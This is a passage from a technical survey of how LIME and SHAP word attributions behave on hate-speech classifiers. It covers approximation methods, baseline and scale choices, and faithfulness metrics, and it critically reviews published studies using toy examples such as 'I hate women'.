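Exact SHAP values require a score for every subset of the words, and a post of ordinary length has too many subsets to score. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known, and describes two standard approximations. One draws random orders of the words and averages over them. Each order of a 23-word post takes 24 scores, but the scores for the blank and the full text are the same every time.

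The other approximation is Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it drops the penalty on the number of words and weights each copy by

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of words that the copy keeps and C(n, k) is the number of different copies that keep k words. For the blank text and the full text the weight is infinite, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. In a ten-word post, a copy that keeps one word or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has 0.0014. The Shapley kernel therefore treats nearly empty copies just like nearly complete ones, whereas LIME's kernel favours copies with few deletions.

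For "I hate women", the six copies between blank and full each have a weight of 1/3. The best linear fit that passes through 0.1 and 0.9 has coefficients of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 for both toy models. These are the exact Shapley values, even though the fit misses the true score by 0.4 on four of the six copies. For longer posts, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the copies, so the weights it gives words vary between runs, as LIME's do. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer scores than sampling random orders did for similar accuracy.

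A bag-of-words logistic regression needs no sampling. Under the assumption that the inputs are independent, Linear SHAP gives each word

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average xᵢ)

in log-odds, where wᵢ is its coefficient, xᵢ is its TF-IDF value in the post and the average comes from a reference collection. Suppose that a word has a coefficient of 3, a value of 0.4 in this post and an average of 0.01. Its weight is 3 × 0.39 = 1.17. If the post doesn't contain the word at all, its weight is 3 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.03, so the absence of a word counts slightly against the label. These amounts are tiny, but a vocabulary has thousands of words. Missingness doesn't forbid them, because the formula treats a TF-IDF value of zero as a value like any other.

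Using zero as the reference removes these extra weights and leaves each word's coefficient times its TF-IDF value. LIME gives roughly the same result, up to a constant factor, when it explains a linear model. Linear SHAP changes one TF-IDF value at a time and holds the rest fixed, so it ignores the rescaling that actually deleting a word can cause. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) derives a similar shortcut for naive Bayes, another common bag-of-words classifier. With a suitable reference, the classifier's Shapley values differ from its ordinary log-odds contributions only by a constant for each word.

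### The partition method for BERT

The SHAP library normally explains a BERT-based classifier with the partition method rather than either of these methods. The library's example for film reviews, *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, and ferret both use it by default.

The partition method arranges the tokens in a tree, with neighbouring tokens in small groups and small groups in larger ones. It divides the score between the largest groups first, then divides each group's share between its parts, continuing down the tree. According to SHAP's current documentation, the results are Owen values, which are related to Shapley values. With a balanced tree, the number of scores needed for an exact answer grows with the square of the number of tokens, whereas for Kernel SHAP it grows exponentially.

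Owen values allow only those orders in which the members of a group return one directly after another. For a linear model this makes no difference, but for others it can. Take a classifier that gives 0.9 only if "I", "hate" and "women" are all present. Shapley's rule gives each word 0.27. If the tree groups "I" with "hate", only four orders remain. "Women" comes last in two of them and so gets 0.4, while the other two words get 0.2 each. The three words matter equally to the classifier, and the difference comes entirely from the tree. (Models A and B still both give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.)

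The method also stops early if it reaches *max_evals*, the limit on the number of scores. SHAP's older notebook *Partition explainer* warns that credit is then often assigned to groups of tokens rather than to individual tokens. In the film review example, the four tokens of "cheap cardboard sets," (the comma is one) share a single weight of −0.022. The library did not measure "cheap" separately, so no weight can be quoted for it. Raising *max_evals* lets the division continue.

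BERT's tokenizer may split long or unusual words into several tokens. The usual practice is to add up the weights of a word's tokens, as *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) does when it uses SHAP to mark words in unsafe prompts. That sum generally differs from the weight the word would have had as a single unit. BERT has a single token for "women", but suppose it had two, and the classifier recognised the word only when both were visible. Model A would then need three tokens, each worth 0.27, so "women" would get 0.53 and "hate" 0.27. In Model B, "hate" would get 0.53 and "women" 0.27. Many slurs and deliberate misspellings do split into several tokens, so adding up the weights can distort the results for the words that matter most in hate speech. Hiding and restoring all of a word's tokens together avoids this problem. *TabSHAP* (2026) does the equivalent for tables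 written out as text, removing each field whole because hiding part of a number can turn an age of 50 into an age of 0.

### What stands in for a hidden word

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score over all the texts that the visible words could belong to. Nobody can compute that average for ordinary language. SHAP's current text software replaces the hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "..." if the tokenizer has none, and scores that single copy instead of averaging.

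The film review example shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. The classifier gives "I like this movie." log-odds of 5.16 in favour of "positive". Replacing "like this" with two mask tokens lowers the log-odds to 0.60, but replacing it with "..." lowers them only to 4.22. The measured effect of the same two words is therefore 4.56 or 0.94, depending on a setting that highlighted text doesn't show.

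The base value can also change, and the weights must add up to the difference between it and the final score. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) fed a language model texts made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. With 25 tokens, the model's output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding. With a single token, the outputs were almost the same, at 1.36 and 1.40. The base value can therefore vary with the length of a post even when the replacement token stays the same.

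Averaging over plausible replacement words is closer to the original definition, but the weights then depend on which words count as plausible. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to hatred of any protected group and 0.1 to everything else. With deletion, "hate" and "women" in "I hate women" get 0.4 each. If half of the plausible replacements for "women" name another protected group, and the replacements for "hate" are always harmless, the average score for "I hate …" is 0.5. "Women" then gets (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2, half its earlier weight, and "hate" gets (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6, although the classifier and the post are unchanged.

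BERT can supply the replacement words, but Balkır and colleagues point out that it predicts the hidden word correctly about half of the time, so predictable words look unimportant whether or not the classifier relies on them.

Averages that take account of the visible words can also give weight to a word that the classifier ignores. If a classifier reacts only to "hate", and a language model tends to fill "I … women" with "hate", then leaving "women" visible raises the average score and gives the word a positive weight. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a real model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. The index still got high importance because it was correlated with measurements the model did use. Sundararajan and Najmi examined a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and all seven still got non-zero values.

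They prefer a single fixed baseline, which guarantees a value of exactly zero for any input the model ignores. This seems better for checking whether a classifier relies on an identity term, since a nonzero value for a term it ignores would falsely suggest bias. However, the classifier then has to score unnatural texts.

### Probability or log-odds

The scale of the score is the other setting that changes the weights. Suppose a logistic regression assigns log-odds of −2 to a post without its two insults and adds 4 for each one.

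| | Log-odds | Probability | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insult | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| One insult | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Both insults | 6 | 0.998 | 1 |
| SHAP value of each insult | 4 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Fall if one insult is deleted | 4 | 0.12 | 0 |

In probability, the first insult added back contributes 0.76 and the second contributes 0.12, so SHAP gives each the average, 0.44. Deleting one insult lowers the probability by only 0.12, so a reader who takes the SHAP value as the effect of a deletion will overestimate it by a factor of almost four. When SHAP is applied to the classifier's decision, each insult gets 0.5, although deleting either one doesn't change the decision. The SHAP value equals the effect of a deletion only in log-odds, and only because this classifier adds up its words' contributions on that scale. Switching to log-odds doesn't help with Models A and B, because "hate"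 and "women" get 2.2 each in both models.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied logistic and probit models with two inputs and found that the three scales can disagree about which input matters most and whether an input counts for or against the outcome. The second disagreement comes from averaging over a reference population. An input at exactly its average value has a weight of zero in log-odds, but knowing its value reduces uncertainty, which can raise the average probability. With one fixed replacement text, a word in a logistic regression always pushes the score in the same direction, but this is not guaranteed for BERT.

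Even with a fixed replacement, the ranking can change with the scale of the output. For one of the film reviews in SHAP's example, the word with the largest weight in absolute value is "Worth" when the output is a probability, at 0.164, ahead of "but" at −0.114. In log-odds, the largest is "but", at −1.74, ahead of "Worth" at 1.25. The change of scale also led the library to group some neighbouring tokens differently.

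SHAP's weights sum correctly in both probabilities and log-odds, as local accuracy requires. In that example's probability run for another review, they add up to the difference between the base value of 0.437 and the score of 0.924. The example nevertheless recommends log-odds on the grounds that probabilities are not additive and the weights sum correctly only after conversion. A better reason to use log-odds is that, unlike probabilities, they don't flatten out at the extremes. However, they also magnify differences too small to matter, so that a rise from 0.998 to 0.9998 counts for slightly more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. SHAP's wrapper for transformer classifiers leaves scores as probabilities by default, so unless a study mentions a conversion, its weights for BERT are probably in probability.

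The choice of scale also matters when an explanation averages over several replacement words. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a score whose log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05. An explanation in log-odds can therefore start from either number, depending on whether the software converts the scores to log-odds before or after averaging them.

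## What do the word weights show about traditional and BERT-based classifiers?

For a linear bag-of-words classifier, LIME and SHAP mostly give the same information as the model's coefficients. In Naive Bayes, the equivalent of a coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio between a word's frequency in hateful posts and its frequency in other posts, which is added to the score each time the word occurs. Running LIME on such a model is still a useful test of LIME, because the correct word weights are known.

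Many traditional classifiers discard very common words such as "the" before counting, so these words cannot affect the score. Their LIME weights therefore provide a second check. If LIME gives "the" a weight of 0.03 in a post, other weights of that size in the same explanation are probably meaningless too.

### LIME on traditional classifiers

Risch, Ruff and Krestel (2020) came close to such a test in *Offensive Language Detection Explained*. They trained several classifiers on about 220,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them labelled toxic. The classifiers included a linear support vector machine (SVM), whose score is a weighted sum of TF-IDF values, and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads words in order. They explained both with LIME and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the model's calculations.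 In a linear model like the SVM, LRP gives each word its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, plus a share of the constant.

*Explaining Offensive Language Detection*, the longer version of the paper, reports that LIME and LRP produced almost identical highlighting for the SVM but differed considerably for the LSTM. In one comment, LIME rated "ignorant" as much more toxic than LRP did. LIME's success on the SVM therefore doesn't guarantee that it will explain a neural network accurately, and a neural network has no word coefficients to check the explanation against.

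The comment was "Nobody got killed. Please tell me why you are an ignorant fool?" For the SVM, both methods highlighted "killed" as well as "fool". The SVM's preprocessing reduces words to their stems, so "killed" and "kill" become the same feature. Risch and colleagues treat the highlighted "killed" as a wrong explanation of the comment's toxicity. They are right, but the highlighting correctly explains the classifier's behaviour and exposes a real fault in the preprocessing. Finding such faults is one of the best uses of word weights. The insult raised the SVM's toxicity score, but not enough for the comment to be labelled toxic.

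Naive Bayes made a different mistake, with its own word probabilities marking rare words such as "Sirhind" and "wazir" as toxic. Naive Bayes usually adds one imaginary occurrence of every word to each class, so that no word has a probability of zero. The toxic class is much smaller than the clean one, so the extra occurrence makes up a larger share of its words, and a word that hardly appears in either class looks toxic.

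For most toxic comments in this dataset, the classification depended on a few swear words. For every classifier, deleting the four highest-weighted words reversed the decision on more than 80% of the toxic comments it had caught. "She looks like a horse", which only the plain LSTM flagged, was an exception. None of its five words is offensive alone, so Risch and colleagues concluded that highlighting words cannot explain such comments.

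### Choosing a classifier by its highlighting

Ibrahim, Arifin and colleagues (2022), in *An Explainable AI Model for Hate Speech Detection on Indonesian Twitter*, used LIME to choose between four classifiers trained on a dataset of 13,169 tweets. Logistic regression, naive Bayes, a random forest and XGBoost all had an F1 score of 0.79 and an accuracy of 82% or 83%. The researchers then picked three hateful tweets at random and looked at which words LIME coloured as evidence for and against hate speech.

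They rejected logistic regression and naive Bayes because "gila" (crazy) counted as evidence against hate speech in one tweet and "perang" (war) did in another. They rejected the random forest because "benci" (hate), "komunis" (communist) and the name of the former president Soeharto counted as evidence against it in the third tweet. That left XGBoost, whose explanations they found the most logical.

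Three tweets are far too few to compare four classifiers. With only a couple of dozen words, one classifier is likely to look best by chance. A better way to investigate "gila" would have been to check its coefficient in the logistic regression, which shows whether the model treats the word as evidence against hate speech or LIME got the sign wrong. The model may well have been reasonable, since the dataset labels abusive language separately from hate speech, and "gila" could be common in tweets that insult someone without being hateful.

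In the master's thesis *Explaining the Predictions of Text Toxicity Classifiers*, Sjöstedt (2021) made the comparison more systematically, running LIME on naive Bayes, logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM and BERT and checking the weights against the words that people had marked as toxic. BERT's weights matched best and those of naive Bayes worst. Better classifiers generally had better-matching weights, though five classifiers are weak evidence of a correlation. The result is also little guide to LIME's accuracy, because weights that match poorly may accurately describe a classifier that relies on the wrong words.

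### Strong language in neural classifiers

Studies of neural classifiers mostly show insults and strong language with high weights, usually in a handful of examples. In *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (2021), Singh, Chen and colleagues at the consultancy PwC assessed a neural hate speech classifier that another team at the firm had built. They wanted to know whether it could distinguish strong words used in free expression from the same words used against someone. In the one tweet they explained with LIME, "filthy" and "sick" counted towards hate, while "vote" and "liberals" counted against it. Strong language also ranked at the top of a SHAP summary of the whole dataset. They concluded that strong language drives the predictions, but neither result shows whether the classifier can distinguish the two uses. To test that, they would have had to compare the weights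 of the same word in hostile and harmless sentences.

In *Explaining Hate Speech Classification with Model-Agnostic Methods*, Nandini and Schmid (2023) fine-tuned BERT on tweets labelled hateful, offensive or neither, with 1,430 tweets per label, and reached an accuracy of 82.6%. They checked LIME's explanations by hand and were satisfied with them. However, before training, they had removed pronouns and common words and reduced the remaining words to their stems. NLTK, the software they used, includes "not" in its standard list of English words to remove, so "I hate cyclists" and "I do not hate cyclists" would probably have reached BERT as the same text. We can therefore learn little from explanations of this classifier about how BERT handles ordinary sentences.

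More recent examples look similar. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) reports that in "you and your stupid java answer", LIME gave "stupid" a weight of 0.247. The paper's software passes such words to a second model, which replaces them with something more polite. According to the paper, LIME will not find every offensive word, and any it misses will stay in the comment.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection* (2025) shows one chart for each of five models that classify Urdu written in Latin letters. The top words include "pagal" (crazy), "bakwass" (nonsense) and "tum" (you). For the three largest models, the researchers ran LIME on English translations and then mapped the English words back to Urdu. Those three charts therefore show Urdu words that were not in the classifier's input when LIME calculated the weights.

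A high weight on an insult is weak evidence that BERT has learned anything beyond a list of insults, because a bag-of-words model can also give insults high weights. The SVM of Risch and colleagues, for example, also highlighted "fool". If BERT is sensitive to context, the same word would get different weights in different sentences. For Model A, the toy classifier that needs both "hate" and "women", the SHAP value of "women" is 0.4 in "I hate women" and 0 in "I admire women". A ranking of words by their average weight over a whole dataset hides such differences, and it also depends on the mix of posts in the dataset.

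### Words and word pieces

The standard LIME package deletes whole words before BERT's tokenizer processes the text, so there are no subword weights to merge. But by default it splits text at every character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore. A disguised insult such as "id*ot" becomes two words, "id" and "ot", each with its own weight.

Software that works on BERT's tokens usually adds up the weights of a word's pieces, but some software averages them. Suppose an insult splits into three pieces with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and another word in the post is a single token with a weight of 0.3. The insult ranks first if the software adds its pieces (0.4) but second if it averages them (0.13). Averaging therefore plays down unusual words and misspellings, which are common in hate speech. Adding avoids this problem, though it can also distort the weights.

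*Explaining BERT-based hate speech detection with LIME and Saliency using Captum*, a notebook that applies LIME to a German BERT classifier, averages the pieces. A more serious problem is that its code deletes each token with a probability of one half, including the special token at the front of the text. BERT's output layer calculates the score from the first token, so in about half of the altered copies it uses an ordinary piece of a word, which fine-tuning never prepared it to do. The weights partly reflect this damage. The notebook reports a correlation of only 0.14 between LIME's weights and the words people chose, compared with 0.66 for a gradient-based method, and the missing special token may be part of the reason. Keeping that token in every copy would avoid the problem.

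### The cost of explaining BERT

By default, LIME runs the classifier on 5,000 altered copies of each post, which is quick for a bag-of-words model but slow for BERT. Explaining all 20,148 HateXplain posts would take about 100 million runs. Methods that use the network's internals need far fewer. In Risch and colleagues' experiments, LIME took up to 40 times as long as LRP. *Zero-shot Code-Mixed Offensive Span Identification through Rationale Extraction* (2022) describes LIME as performing better than other methods but significantly slower than integrated gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

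Researchers often make fewer than 5,000 copies to save time. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* uses 500, the German notebook uses 200, and *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses 128. The random error is about three times as large with 500 copies as with 5,000, five times as large with 200 and six times as large with 128. The notebook's author found that results varied between runs and recommended averaging several runs.

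For short texts, scoring every possible copy can take even less computation. One of the German sentences, "Frauen gehören in die Küche" (women belong in the kitchen), has five words, so deleting whole words gives only 31 copies to score, less than a sixth of the notebook's 200 runs.

### Mixed languages

Qureshi and colleagues also studied Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. They compared LIME with three methods that use gradients or attention weights, and showed results for two posts. The other methods often marked pieces inside compound slurs, while LIME, which works on whole words, often missed parts of them.

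LIME may have missed parts of slurs because a slur can span two written words, either of which is enough for a high score. Deleting one of them then changes the score little, as in the toy classifier Model B. The small number of copies may also have hidden some effects. The two posts are not typical of the dataset, however. When the researchers compared each method's highest-ranked words with the words that annotators had marked in the Hinglish posts, LIME had an F1 score of 0.45 and the next best method 0.23. The missing parts of slurs are a reason to inspect LIME's output on mixed-language text, but they don't show that LIME is the worse method for it.

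### Right-to-left scripts

In Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, charts of word weights can be unreadable even when the weights are correct. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, trained logistic regressions on hate speech and offensive language datasets in the four languages and drew the usual SHAP and LIME charts. The labels came out in reverse order, and in the three languages that use Arabic script, the letters of a word did not join up. Matplotlib, the library that draws the charts, caused these faults, so they appeared in both the SHAP and LIME charts.

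To measure it, they drew 200 words per language, used text recognition software to read them back, and calculated the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed divided by the length of the word. A rate of 0 means the software read the word perfectly, and a rate near 1 means the label is unreadable. They also tested a popular workaround that rearranges the letters before Matplotlib draws them.

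| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | 3.10.8 with workaround | Matplotlib 3.11.0 | 3.11.0 with workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixes the problem. The remaining errors in Urdu and Hebrew come mainly from the recognition software, which also misreads correctly drawn text in those languages. But the new version reverses the text automatically, so for anyone who still uses the workaround, the text is reversed twice and the labels become unreadable, with no error message. Zia and Malik offer a package that works with both versions. The bars still run from left to right, and nobody has tested whether native readers understand the corrected charts better.

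These classifiers use whole words. With BERT, the software would also have to merge word pieces before drawing the labels, because a fragment of a word in Arabic script has no proper written form of its own.

### Agreement between LIME, SHAP and word counts

Researchers sometimes take it as a sign that a classifier understands a label when LIME and SHAP highlight the same words and those words are typical of that label in the data. *Ben-Misandry* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a Bengali study, found this kind of agreement. It used 5,000 comments written by GPT-4.1 in six categories, five of them kinds of contempt for men. The best classifier averaged the outputs of two BERT-related models and reached 96.6% accuracy.

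In one comment from a category that includes derailing discussions of men's issues, SHAP gave the largest weight to "kastodi" (custody). LIME ranked the same words highest, and "kastodi" was also the word most typical of that category in the dataset. Nipu and colleagues warn that this shows only consistency with the data. GPT-4.1 may use a narrower range of phrases for each category than real people do, and the classifier may have learned those phrases.

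They are right, and the argument applies to human-written data too. The three pieces of evidence are not independent, because LIME and SHAP both query the same classifier, which learned from the data that the word counts describe. A logistic regression that uses only word frequencies would produce very similar agreement. Model B would too. LIME and SHAP both highlight "hate" and "women" in "I hate women", and both words would be typical of the posts it flags, yet it also flags "I hate oranges". In the Bengali dataset, a linear SVM that used only short character sequences reached 91.8%, so telling most of these comments apart takes little understanding of what they mean.

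Agreement between LIME and SHAP makes it less likely that a word was highlighted only because of one method's sampling. To find out whether the classifier has learned more than vocabulary, researchers need texts whose correct label differs from the one their words suggest. "Kastodi" is a good word to test because it also appears in harmless discussions of custody. If the classifier flagged real comments of that kind, it would have learned the word itself.

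## How do LIME and SHAP score in tests of faithfulness?

Nobody knows the correct word weights for a network like BERT, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They delete the words a method ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's score falls. This assumes the classifier still behaves normally when words are missing, which is disputed.

### Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency score

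Most studies use one or both of two scores. Let x be the post, r the rationale (here, the words with the highest weights) and f the classifier's probability for the label it predicted for the full post. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency score = f(x) − f(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.90 for a whole post, 0.30 for the post without its rationale, and 0.85 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and the sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good results, since high comprehensiveness means the classifier relied on the rationale and a low sufficiency score means the rationale was almost enough by itself. The sufficiency score is negative if the rationale alone gets a higher probability than the whole post, for instance because the other words counted against the label.

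A five-word rationale covers most of a short post but only a small part of a long one. The transformer explanation library *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores rationales of several lengths rather than one fixed length. It drops the tokens with negative weights, builds ten rationales from the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, and averages the score over all ten.

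The two toy classifiers show what averaging does. Model A gives "I hate women" 0.9 only because both "hate" and "women" are present, while either word would be enough for Model B. Take a method that ranks "hate" first and "women" second:

| Rationale | Model A: comprehensiveness | Model A: sufficiency score | Model B: comprehensiveness | Model B: sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
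| hate, women | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

No other ranking scores higher on either model. An average comprehensiveness of 0.4 is therefore the maximum for Model B but only half the maximum for Model A. Because the scores depend on both the classifier and the explanation, they can be used to rank two methods on the same classifier, but not to show that a method is more faithful on one classifier than on another.

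### The first results on HateXplain

Mathew and colleagues published both scores along with their dataset. They used the five highest-ranked tokens as the rationale because annotators had highlighted about five per post. They tested on a tenth of the data and compared LIME with attention weights, which record how strongly the network draws on each token when it combines information from the whole post. Their four classifiers with attention were two BERT models and two BiRNNs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. One model of each kind was also trained to direct its attention towards the words annotators had highlighted.

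| Classifier | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: attention | Sufficiency score: LIME | Sufficiency score: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 0.308 | 0.278 | −0.075 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN trained on rationales | 0.343 | 0.281 | −0.075 | 0.039 |
| BERT | 0.436 | 0.447 | 0.008 | 0.057 |
| BERT trained on rationales | 0.500 | 0.424 | 0.004 | 0.160 |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that LIME is more faithful than attention. LIME scores better in every comparison except comprehensiveness on ordinary BERT, where attention is ahead by 0.011. In the sufficiency tests on BERT, the five tokens that LIME picked gave almost the same probability as the full post.

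The rise from 0.436 to 0.500 doesn't show that training on rationales made LIME more faithful, because the second BERT is a different classifier and may depend more heavily on a few words. The score of 0.436 is also hard to judge because the results include no figure for deleting five random tokens. Five tokens are about a fifth of a typical post, so even a random deletion would probably lower the probability somewhat.

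*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) repeated the experiment with LIME on a rationale-trained BERT and reports values in line with the original results. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) still uses the original models as its baselines. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.52 between the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. The negative sign is expected, since comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low, but the correlation is weak enough that a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

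### SHAP in the misogyny benchmark

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, tested SHAP but not LIME. They fine-tuned BERT models on 4,000 English and 5,000 Italian tweets and compared SHAP with three other attribution methods: integrated gradients; the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the classifier's score is to small changes in the numbers that represent a token; and Sampling-and-Occlusion, which hides a word while varying the words around it.

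They deleted one token at a time and compared the change in the probability of "misogynous" with the token's weight. The English classifier wrongly gave "Ann is in the kitchen" a probability of 0.53:

| | Ann | is | in | the | kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change when deleted | −0.404 | +0.154 | +0.127 | −0.126 | −0.243 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Sampling-and-Occlusion | 0.28 | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
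| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.33 | −0.22 |

SHAP ranks the tokens in the same order as the deletions do, apart from a tie between "Ann" and "kitchen". Integrated gradients gets every sign wrong, giving positive weights only to the two words whose deletion raises the probability. The plain gradient picks out the right top two words, but all its weights are positive, so it can't show that a word counts against the label. The results are similar for "You are a smart woman", another false alarm. Deleting "woman" lowers the probability by 0.476, and SHAP gives the word a weight of 0.78, while integrated gradients gives it −0.20.

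Attanasio and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion are faithful and recommend them for misogyny classifiers. Their evidence is a handful of individually discussed sentences, with no averages over the test sets, and SHAP isn't faithful in all of them. In one example, the classifier correctly gives a misogynous tweet a probability of 0.90. SHAP assigns its second-highest weight, 0.24, to a vulgar verb, but deleting that verb changes the probability by only 0.0002. Deleting a gendered insult from the same tweet lowers the probability by 0.134.

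This may not be an error by SHAP's own definition. SHAP averages a word's effect over versions of the text in which other words are hidden too. The verb could matter a great deal once the insult is gone, but the single deletion doesn't test that case.

An Italian sentence shows the same difference more clearly. It opens with a two-word swearing formula, and the classifier gives the sentence a probability of 0.03. Deleting the first word of the formula raises the probability by 0.95, and deleting only the second raises it by 0.80. SHAP gives the first word −0.69 and the second −0.01. The second word is a sexist insult on its own, and SHAP gives it +0.15 when the first word is deleted. Its near-zero average in the full sentence would make sense if the word lowers the probability as part of the formula and raises it otherwise. A reader who saw only the −0.01 would wrongly conclude that the classifier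 hardly used the word.

### SHAP against attention on four transformers

A larger comparison of SHAP comes from Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, a newer relative, on film reviews and separately on 24,783 tweets. For the tweets, the classifiers had to separate hate speech from everything else, including merely offensive posts. The test replaced the top one, three or five tokens with the mask token in 200 random texts from each dataset and recorded the average change in the classifier's confidence. These are the results for the tweets, in percentage points:

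| Classifier | SHAP, one token | Attention, one token | SHAP, five tokens | Attention, five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14.2 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 16.8 | 9.4 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 12.6 | 7.9 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 18.1 | 10.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP is ahead for every classifier and every number of masked tokens. It is also ahead on the film reviews, where all the changes are larger. With five tokens masked, the change for DeBERTa is 49.3 points with SHAP and 33.2 with attention.

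Unlike comprehensiveness, the metric takes the absolute change in confidence, so a rise counts as much as a fall. A method that picked out words that count against the predicted label could therefore score well. The test also hides words with the mask token, which is SHAP's usual baseline for BERT, and this probably gives SHAP an advantage over attention.

The data has more serious problems. Only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech, so a random sample of 200 would contain about twelve hateful ones, and the results mostly describe explanations for the label "not hate". The reported accuracies, 85.1% to 91.3%, are all below the 94.2% that a classifier would get by always answering "not hate". With so few hateful tweets, BERT's accuracy of 87.4% limits its F1 score, averaged over the two labels, to about 70, but the paper reports 85.9. Either the test set or the scores can't be as described,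 so the table is weak evidence about hate speech, though the direction of the result is plausible.

Firmawan and Darnoto also used 50 neutral sentences to check whether token rankings stay stable between the two domains. They report higher rank correlations for SHAP (0.55 to 0.64) than for attention (0.36 to 0.47). These correlations are a poor measure of faithfulness, because a film review classifier and a hate speech classifier perform different tasks, and a faithful method should rank words differently for them.

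### LIME against integrated gradients

The sharpest conflict is over integrated gradients. Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024), in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, found LIME more faithful, while Qureshi and colleagues found integrated gradients far ahead on HateXplain. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Counter speech experiment | Multilingual experiment |
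|---|---|---|
| Classifier | BERT, fine-tuned normally | RoBERTa for English, XLM-RoBERTa for Hinglish, trained to give explanations that match human rationales |
| Task | Find replies that oppose hate | Find hateful, offensive or bullying posts |
| Texts | 535 YouTube comments, 55 Twitter replies | HateXplain and a Hinglish bullying dataset |
| Deletion | Each of the top four tokens in turn | The top 3 to 25 words, or all words above a threshold |
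| Measure | Correlation between a token's weight and the change in probability | Fall in the classifier's confidence |
| LIME | −0.54 (Twitter replies) | 0.25 in English, 0.41 in Hinglish (top words) |
| Integrated gradients | −0.16 (Twitter replies) | 0.72 in English, 0.41 in Hinglish (top words) |

In the counter speech experiment, a more negative correlation is better, because deleting a token with a large weight should cause a large fall in the predicted probability. LIME did best, followed by GlobEnc, a method based on attention, at −0.39, and then SHAP. These correlations are medians over only 55 texts, and each text's correlation seems to rest on just four tokens, which makes it very noisy. Even for LIME, deleting a top token often made little difference, and the median change in probability was close to zero for all three methods on both datasets. Böck and colleagues suggest that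 the remaining pieces of a word may still carry its meaning, or that another swear word may have the same effect.

Qureshi and colleagues' Hinglish results only partly support their conclusion that integrated gradients is the most faithful method on both datasets. When the top words are deleted, integrated gradients ties with LIME, and a simpler gradient method that multiplies each token's gradient by its input values comes first, at 0.68. Integrated gradients leads only when thresholds are used, with 0.82 to LIME's 0.45.

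The conflict most likely comes from the training. Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each explanation method and appear to have scored each method on its own classifier. If so, the scores compare four pairs of classifier and method, and a classifier that depends on a few words will produce large falls whichever method finds those words. They also trained classifiers without this extra step but give no faithfulness scores for them. Running all four methods on one of those classifiers would show how much of integrated gradients' lead comes from the method and not from the classifier it was paired with.

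LIME was also handicapped by the small number of altered copies and by a ten-word limit on its rationales. The other methods' rationales went up to 25 words, which is longer than the average HateXplain post, and deleting a whole post naturally produces a large fall. The length limit can't be the full explanation, however, because Qureshi and colleagues report that LIME's falls stay low across the lengths they tried.

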